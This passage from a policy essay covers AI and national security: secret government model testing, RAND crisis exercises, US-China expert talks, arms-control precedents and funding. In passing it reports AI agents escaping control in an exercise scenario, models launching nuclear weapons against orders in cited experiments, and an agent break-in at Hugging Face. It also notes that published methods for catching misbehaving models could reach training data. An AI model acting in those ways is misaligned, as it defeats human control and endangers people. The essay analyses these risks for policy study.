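One objection to this cooperation is that security agencies can see and use what companies and academics discover, but nobody outside can see what the agencies do with it. *Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* (2024), an online essay, compares this to a one-way mirror and argues that the best secret AI will therefore always be at least as capable as the best public one. Research on making models obey their designers could also help an agency build a model that is good at cyberattacks or propaganda, because the methods work for whatever values the designers choose.

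The essay is about the military contracts that AI companies began to sign in 2024, not the testing institutes. It offers no evidence that any agency has built such a model, and says that outsiders would have no way of finding out. The worry is reasonable but impossible to test, whereas it is easier to check what governments have given back from joint testing.

| Project | What the government returned | What outsiders can see |
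|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing with Anthropic | A list of warning signs, and checks on the classifier | The method and overall accuracy |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws (ordered June 2026) | Coordinated repairs | The repairs, once released |
| Testing framework for frontier models (August 2026) | Notice that a model counts as frontier, "as appropriate" | Not even the framework, as of September |
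| Guidance on control incidents (October 2026) | Ten recommended practices | All of it |

The clearinghouse comes from the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs officials to work with the industry on finding flaws and distributing patches. The same order led to the testing framework. The NSA, CISA and the Treasury were to develop a secret benchmark for deciding which models count as frontier, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had finished the framework by 3 August but hadn't disclosed the document, the measures it uses or the starting date. The framework was still unpublished the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework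 for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The classified side shares some of what it learns, mostly with companies, which get a list of warning signs or an answer about their own model. University researchers get the published advice without the test results behind it, so they can't check whether the advice is any good. Ethicists aren't told whether the NSA learned a new way to search people's messages from the same tests.

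The history of cryptography, the essay's own comparison, is more mixed than the essay suggests. In the 1970s the NSA helped shape the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for civilian use, and outsiders suspected sabotage. Around 1990, academics discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers and found that this one resisted it unusually well, because its designers at IBM and the NSA had already known about the attack, though they kept it secret. The NSA had also pressed for a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key. The agency had therefore both strengthened and weakened the cipher, and the public waited more than 15 years for proof of the improvement.

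There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. A published list of nuclear warning signs would show people how to avoid them. Generous and colleagues add a reason particular to AI. Models learn from public text, so if researchers publish their methods for catching a misbehaving model, those methods may end up in the next model's training data. They compare this to handing an enemy your war plans. Their argument should trouble safety researchers, who mostly publish such methods so that others can find mistakes in them.

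The need for secrecy doesn't justify hiding everything, though. The NNSA protected its secrets and still let Anthropic publish a detection rate, so the testing centre could presumably say which models it had tested, what kinds of risk it had looked for and whether the developer had fixed the problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". For the details that have to stay secret, the government could give a few outside researchers security clearances to check its tests, but they couldn't tell their colleagues what they had found.

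## Exercises, expert talks and people who work in both fields

People outside government have tried to connect the communities in ways that don't require secret information, such as role-playing exercises, unofficial talks between rivals, and jobs that move specialists from one field to another. Organisers have rarely published any measure of what these efforts changed.

### A crisis in two hours

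In a tabletop exercise, people discuss what they would do in an invented crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one such exercise, which RAND began in spring 2025.

Each run takes two hours, and the 10 to 16 players don't have to prepare. They play the cabinet members who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the first turn, players learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knows who did it. An expert briefs them and answers questions, and they discuss options and recommend a response to the president.

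The second turn is set a week later. The players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories. The players then reconsider their advice. Note-takers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts compare the notes from different runs to see what the players didn't know and what plans or equipment they wished they had.

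The players' main problem was working out who was responsible for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly do both at once, so some players looked for steps that would help in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

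All four groups wanted a way to shut down selected machines without shutting down everything, and a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI. Two groups couldn't agree on the public's role, as some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would smash equipment the country needed. Players in two groups discussed civil rights when they considered building shutdown switches into many products.

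RAND's figures add up to 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts. Eleven of the officials made up the whole of the fourth group. The requests that all four groups made deserve more attention than the rest because they didn't come only from people who study AI for a living.

It is less surprising that players wanted plans for a rogue AI, because the scenario included one. Smith and colleagues say they chose to emphasise loss of control because the harm could be so large. They also counted needs that the discussion only implied, so the lists partly reflect the analysts' judgement. An exercise like this is useful for finding gaps in planning, but it can't show how likely the crisis is. The scenario became easier to take seriously after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although they did far less damage than the AI in the scenario.

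RAND has repeated the format many times. Rich Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at 13 or 14 players per run. RAND's web page *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now refers to "hundreds" of simulations. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports another scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes one on biological threats, which led to proposals for better disease surveillance and more intelligence work.

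### Intelligence Rising and the Ottawa workshop

In the game Intelligence Rising, players run governments and AI companies that are trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform the world. Its designers started with a loose role-play in 2018 and turned it into a tabletop game with firmer rules the next year. Facilitators who ran it between 2020 and 2024 say that races between teams were destabilising, and that players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. An independent interviewer collected these lessons from three lead facilitators, who had watched many games but were also judging a project they had worked on for years.

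The organisers planned a better test. *Intelligence Rising*, a web page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, says that participants fill in surveys before and after playing and that publications using the results will follow "shortly". CSER doesn't appear to have published a comparison of the two surveys.

Canada's exercise included more working officials. On 26 March 2025, about 30 people, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, met for a day in Ottawa. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted the exercise. Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain in *AI National Security Scenarios* that the organisers built scenarios for 2030 from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it,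 and how many developers are near the frontier.

The five scenarios ranged from AI that had barely improved since 2025 to a superintelligence that nobody could control. The three in between were a world that relied heavily on AI just short of human level, one with several controllable superintelligences and one with a single controllable superintelligence. A security official and a civil liberties lawyer might both fear this last scenario, because whoever controlled the system could become a tyrant. The report recommends checks to stop a company boss, political leader or country from taking control in this way. It also recommends that nobody build AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable.

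Three of the five scenarios involved superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they chose scenarios to highlight neglected risks and invited readers to consider them even if they seemed unlikely. That is a reasonable way to run a workshop, but the number of alarming scenarios is not evidence of how likely any of them is.

Later citations of the report can omit this distinction. Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian policy paper, says the exercise's conclusion was that governments must prepare for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. The workshop's finding was that governments should prepare for a full range of futures, including that possibility. The citation shows that the workshop reached people who write about defence policy, but it doesn't show whether any Canadian department changed its plans.

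### How to find out whether an exercise works

Measuring the effect wouldn't be especially hard. Suppose 20 per cent of officials who haven't played would draw up a plan for an AI emergency within six months, and an exercise would raise that to 40 per cent. The organisers could randomly choose half of those who signed up to play now, and let the rest play six months later. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, they would need

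*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 78

people in each half. The number would be somewhat higher in practice, because people who play together influence one another. RAND's 52 runs had about 700 places, so it could have done this several times over, if enough of its players were officials whose job includes planning.

A survey at the end of an exercise would be cheaper but would measure the wrong thing. Players who have just spent two hours imagining a disaster will probably say they are more worried, but they may have forgotten about it by the next budget meeting. IST's survey also suggests that many security specialists were already worried. If institutions are the main obstacle, it is more useful to check whether a department wrote the plan, paid for it and practised it.

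### Ranking risks with China

Exercises usually bring together people from one country, whereas Track II dialogues let experts from rival states try out ideas on each other without committing their governments to them. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held such a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019.

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a product of that dialogue, Sisson starts with what the two governments should discuss first, since they can't negotiate about everything at once. A military crisis might begin with an AI error, a signal distorted by the weather, or a decision to attack the other side's system. Sisson suggests ranking such dangers by probability multiplied by seriousness, by the number of ways the governments can foresee each one happening, or by how close the systems are to military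 use, starting with the closest.

The invented numbers below show that these methods can disagree completely.

| System | Chance of a crisis in a year | Deaths in a crisis | Expected deaths | Foreseeable scenarios | Ready for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that identifies ships in drone video | 5% | 100 | 5 | 12 | Now |
| Cyber weapon that copies itself | 1% | 5,000 | 50 | 20 | In one year |
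| AI advice on missile warnings | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 4 | In three years |

The first method ranks missile warnings highest, the second the cyber weapon, and the third the ship software. The first depends on a probability that nobody can measure, although it looks the most rigorous. If the real chance of a missile-warning crisis were below 0.005 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the cyber weapon would rank higher. Sisson admits that there is no accepted way to estimate such probabilities and no basis for trusting one method over another.

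Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the dialogue, would combine the methods by dealing with mature systems first and watching for sudden advances in immature ones. Sun also warns that a human "in the loop" may have no real chance to intervene, a problem humanitarian lawyers have raised about targeting systems. Xiao Qian, another Chinese member, thinks the two countries are caught in a security dilemma and could start with less sensitive subjects, such as AI safety principles.

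Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, sees an obstacle that better ranking wouldn't remove, which is that inspectors can't easily tell military AI software from civilian software, or a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. Letting inspectors look closely enough to be sure could expose the drone's weaknesses. Kahl therefore suggests steps that need less inspection, such as countries warning each other before exercises with drone swarms, sharing the principles behind their testing, and promising not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command systems.

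The most plausible success of the expert talks is the 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kahl and Xiao both mention it, but neither claims the dialogue produced it. The United States had promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in any nuclear launch and, with Britain and France, had urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. The talks may have made it easier for Beijing to agree, but it might have agreed without them.

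### Companies and armed forces at the UN

Brookings' talks mostly involve policy specialists. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has also brought in companies that develop AI. In 2024 it and Microsoft launched the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, where companies, military experts and researchers from several regions, including rival powers, discuss topics such as the data used to train military systems and the human role in using them. In March 2025 UNIDIR held a larger conference in Geneva on the same themes.

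These meetings bring together more of the divided communities than most do, because an officer can ask an engineer directly how a model fails, and a lawyer can hear the answer. They can also reach governments that will never host a frontier AI company but may buy its products. However, Microsoft sells software to armed forces, so it has a commercial interest in how governments define responsible use. Counting delegates wouldn't show whether a ministry has changed how it buys or tests its systems.

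### What Pugwash achieved

Organisers of such talks often hope to repeat the success of the nuclear scientists. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the danger of nuclear war. The meetings that followed let American and Soviet scientists discuss technical problems, including how to detect a secret nuclear test, when their governments barely trusted each other. The Pugwash Conferences and Joseph Rotblat, a founder, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

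In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler suggested how such ideas become policy. In the late 1950s a group of American scientists and strategists, some of them at RAND, developed the theory that enemies could both gain by limiting weapons that tempt either side to strike first. Several advised or joined the Kennedy administration. They also explained their ideas to Soviet counterparts, at Pugwash and elsewhere. In 1967 the Soviet premier still argued that missile defences would save lives, but in 1972 his government signed a treaty limiting them.

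Adler called the nuclear strategists an epistemic community, a network of experts who share knowledge, goals and ways of judging whether a claim is true. Today's three communities don't fit that description very well. They disagree about what a safety case is, and about whether a model's behaviour in a fictional office scenario is evidence of how it would behave in a real military headquarters. Much of the nuclear strategists' evidence also came from games and reasoning, and no two nuclear-armed states had ever fought a nuclear war, but physicists in Moscow and Washington could at least agree on what a bomb would do.

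They could also agree on measurements. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show that an AI model won't recommend a nuclear strike.

Biological weapons may be a closer precedent. Private companies do much of the research, the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and skills spread easily. Fujimoto and Benz note that governments have failed for decades to agree on a system of inspections for the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. AI presents the same difficulties, and it changes faster than biology does.

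Even in nuclear arms control, the influence of experts is easy to exaggerate. Missile defences were expensive and easy to overwhelm with more missiles, so leaders had reasons to limit them whatever the scientists said. Expert contacts also did not prevent New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, from expiring in February 2026. Adler's account makes it plausible that experts can change policy, but also suggests they need allies in office and a proposal that already suits both governments.

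### Who hires and who pays

Some people carry ideas between the communities by changing jobs. Jason Matheny, whose checklist of questions guided the intelligence agency IARPA, later founded CSET, the Georgetown think tank, in 2019. He then worked in the White House and became president of RAND in 2022. CSET hired both people who could read Chinese technical papers and people who knew the Pentagon. CNAS has published work on AI by former officers and by safety researchers.

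Fellowships bring technical specialists into policy work on a larger scale. TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places AI and biosecurity specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. When a legislator has to vote on autonomous weapons, a fellow may be the only person on the staff who has trained a model. These programmes can count how many fellows stay in government, but it is much harder to tell whether a fellow changed a bill, because staff rarely get public credit.

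Moving people between fields doesn't always spread caution. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives, including OpenAI's product chief, part-time lieutenant colonels to help it adopt new technology.

A few donors also connect many of these efforts by funding them. CSET began with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, which has also given money to Horizon and to the RAND centre behind the AGI exercises. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype and co-founded CSER and the Future of Life Institute, is another of that centre's donors. The Future of Life Institute was a partner in IST's survey and has supported work on AI and global risks by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that nuclear scientists founded in 1945.

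The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes one of its meetings, where two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, joined experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and industry to look for "no-regrets" steps the government could take against misuse and loss of control. A campaign group that wants to ban superintelligence would have found it harder to gather the same people under its own name, which is why donors find partners like the federation useful.

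RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. Even if that is true, a donor can still affect the conclusions readers see by choosing whom to fund. Suppose 20 research groups study advanced AI and half of them expect a catastrophe. If a donor funds eight of those ten and two of the others, and every group reports honestly, 80 per cent of the funded reports will be alarming. Readers may take this as independent agreement among experts.

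CNAS takes money from defence contractors as well as safety donors, and the contractors gain when the Pentagon buys more. A donor with a direct financial interest may be a greater danger to research than one with a sincere belief, though the sincere donor can be just as wrong. Donors' preferences were a problem for Pugwash too, since the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who paid for its first meeting, was an outspoken supporter of better relations with Moscow. Readers can partly allow for such preferences by checking whether groups with different donors reach the same conclusion.

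### Should AI researchers lead on arms control?

Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI researchers have to help lead research on arms control for military AI, rather than only attend other people's meetings. Arms control has reduced past dangers, they say, but existing methods can't handle military AI because nobody has precisely defined the dangers or found ways to verify limits on them. AI researchers could, for example, work out which parts of a model a country could show inspectors without giving away its secrets.

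The strongest part of their case is about accidents. When a weapon kills someone by mistake, governments usually prevent escalation by explaining what went wrong and promising to fix it. A government whose AI-controlled drone sank a ship might not be able to explain why, or to guarantee that it wouldn't happen again, so the country that lost the ship would have good reason to doubt that it was an accident. AI researchers could help both sides agree beforehand on what records such a weapon should keep.

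Fujimoto and Benz also discuss Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of five American missiles to be a false alarm and didn't report an attack. Reflected sunlight had triggered the warning. Petrov departed from procedure, something armies normally discourage in people and try to eliminate in machines. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether a military AI could be allowed to disobey in this way. In the experiments they cite, however, models launched nuclear weapons against orders. An engineer would have to build a system that refuses disastrous orders without ever taking disastrous action on its own, and nobody knows how to test for that reliably. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that if disobedience is too risky, it may be better not to build the system. They also suggest that each country might insist that its enemies keep humans in control.

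Their claim that no arms control agreement could be enforced between countries that rely on today's models goes too far. Governments have verified such agreements by counting missiles and launchers, never by checking what a leader was thinking, and they could still count those weapons if an AI was advising the president.

They also suggest limiting military computing power, which would give inspectors something physical to measure. They think this might be more acceptable than limits on all AI. But the Pentagon buys models that companies have trained for general use, so a limit on military training wouldn't cover those models. This is an example of the difficulty Kahl described in telling military AI from civilian AI.

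In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) are less interested in treaties. The team includes neuroscientists at Harvard and an author from the US Army War College. They argue that AI researchers have been largely absent from government discussions of military AI, even though armed forces complain of lacking technical expertise.

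They would start with a new definition of which systems need extra oversight. A system would qualify if it can't work without machine learning, with the risks that brings, and if it contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only gives advice. The headquarters targeting tool would qualify, although the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons doesn't cover it. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1980s that homes in on radar signals by itself, would not, because its simple tracking is predictable and older rules already cover it. The definition would direct attention to software that might fail in unfamiliar terrain, whether or not a person makes the decision to fire.

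Simmons-Edler and colleagues want to ban AI that launches nuclear weapons and "AI generals" that give orders to soldiers. For other systems, they propose a voluntary international group to set testing standards and revise them as the technology changes. Countries could do the tests themselves and keep the details secret, which avoids some of the problems of inspection. But a voluntary group would have little influence over countries that stay out, and neither the United States nor China endorsed even the non-binding text at the 2026 summit in A Coruña.

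They also want to protect researchers. Under the law of war, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. It isn't clear how this applies to a university's computers if an army uses a model trained on them. They argue that universities and companies should keep civilian and military work separate and tell staff who is paying for it. There is some tension in asking researchers to get more involved in military policy while keeping more distance from military money, but judges and safety inspectors do something similar.

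### Does helping armed forces make anyone safer?

Some people in AI safety think this effort could backfire. Supporters of engagement say that armed forces will use AI anyway, so someone who understands its failures should be involved. Opponents answer that warnings about AI's power make officials want it more, and that reliable AI is easier to put into a weapon. Cass-Beggs and da Mota themselves note that better reliability can speed up adoption by making people trust the technology.

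The invented example of two rival states shows how both sides could be right. Deploying early carried an 8 per cent chance of failure, and waiting a year cut it to 2 per cent. If safety researchers halve both chances, deploying early adds 3 to a state's expected loss instead of 6. It then makes sense to deploy early if the harm from being overtaken exceeds 60, down from 120.

| Harm from being overtaken | Before the safety research | After |
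|---|---|---|
| 50 | Both wait and lose 2 each | Both wait and lose 1 each |
| 100 | Both wait and lose 2 each | Both deploy and lose 4 each |
| 500 | Both deploy and lose 8 each | Both deploy and lose 4 each |

The research halves the states' losses if they were going to rush anyway, but if they were hesitating, they can end up deploying because of it and be worse off. If researchers instead only made the year of testing more effective, so that it cut the chance of failure to 1 per cent, a state would have more to gain by waiting and the break-even would rise to 140.

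The Pentagon's 2026 strategy suggests that it is already rushing to adopt many uses of AI, which is a reason for safety researchers to work with it on those uses. Uses that officials say they don't want, such as autonomous weapons without human involvement, are closer to the middle row. Making these systems more reliable might remove one of the main reasons for holding back. Safety researchers could reasonably help the Pentagon test a targeting tool but refuse to help it build a weapon that chooses its own targets.

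The national security and AI safety communities borrow ideas from each other, and the safety community may also adopt bad ones. In 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter one another from racing to dominance by threatening to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead. The proposal adapts nuclear deterrence to one of the safety community's fears. Participants in the Ottawa workshop also raised the possibility of agreed rules for such sabotage. But RAND's players couldn't tell at first whether a cyberattack came from China or from an AI acting alone. A country whose data centre suddenly failed would also be unsure of the cause, and might retaliate for an accident.

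Nuclear scientists never settled this argument either. In 1944, Rotblat left the atomic bomb project after learning that Germany wasn't close to having a bomb, and he did most of his disarmament work outside government. Hans Bethe opposed the hydrogen bomb, then worked on it, and later used his standing as a government adviser to argue for a ban on nuclear tests. The 1963 treaty that banned most of these tests needed both people officials would listen to and people the other side would trust.
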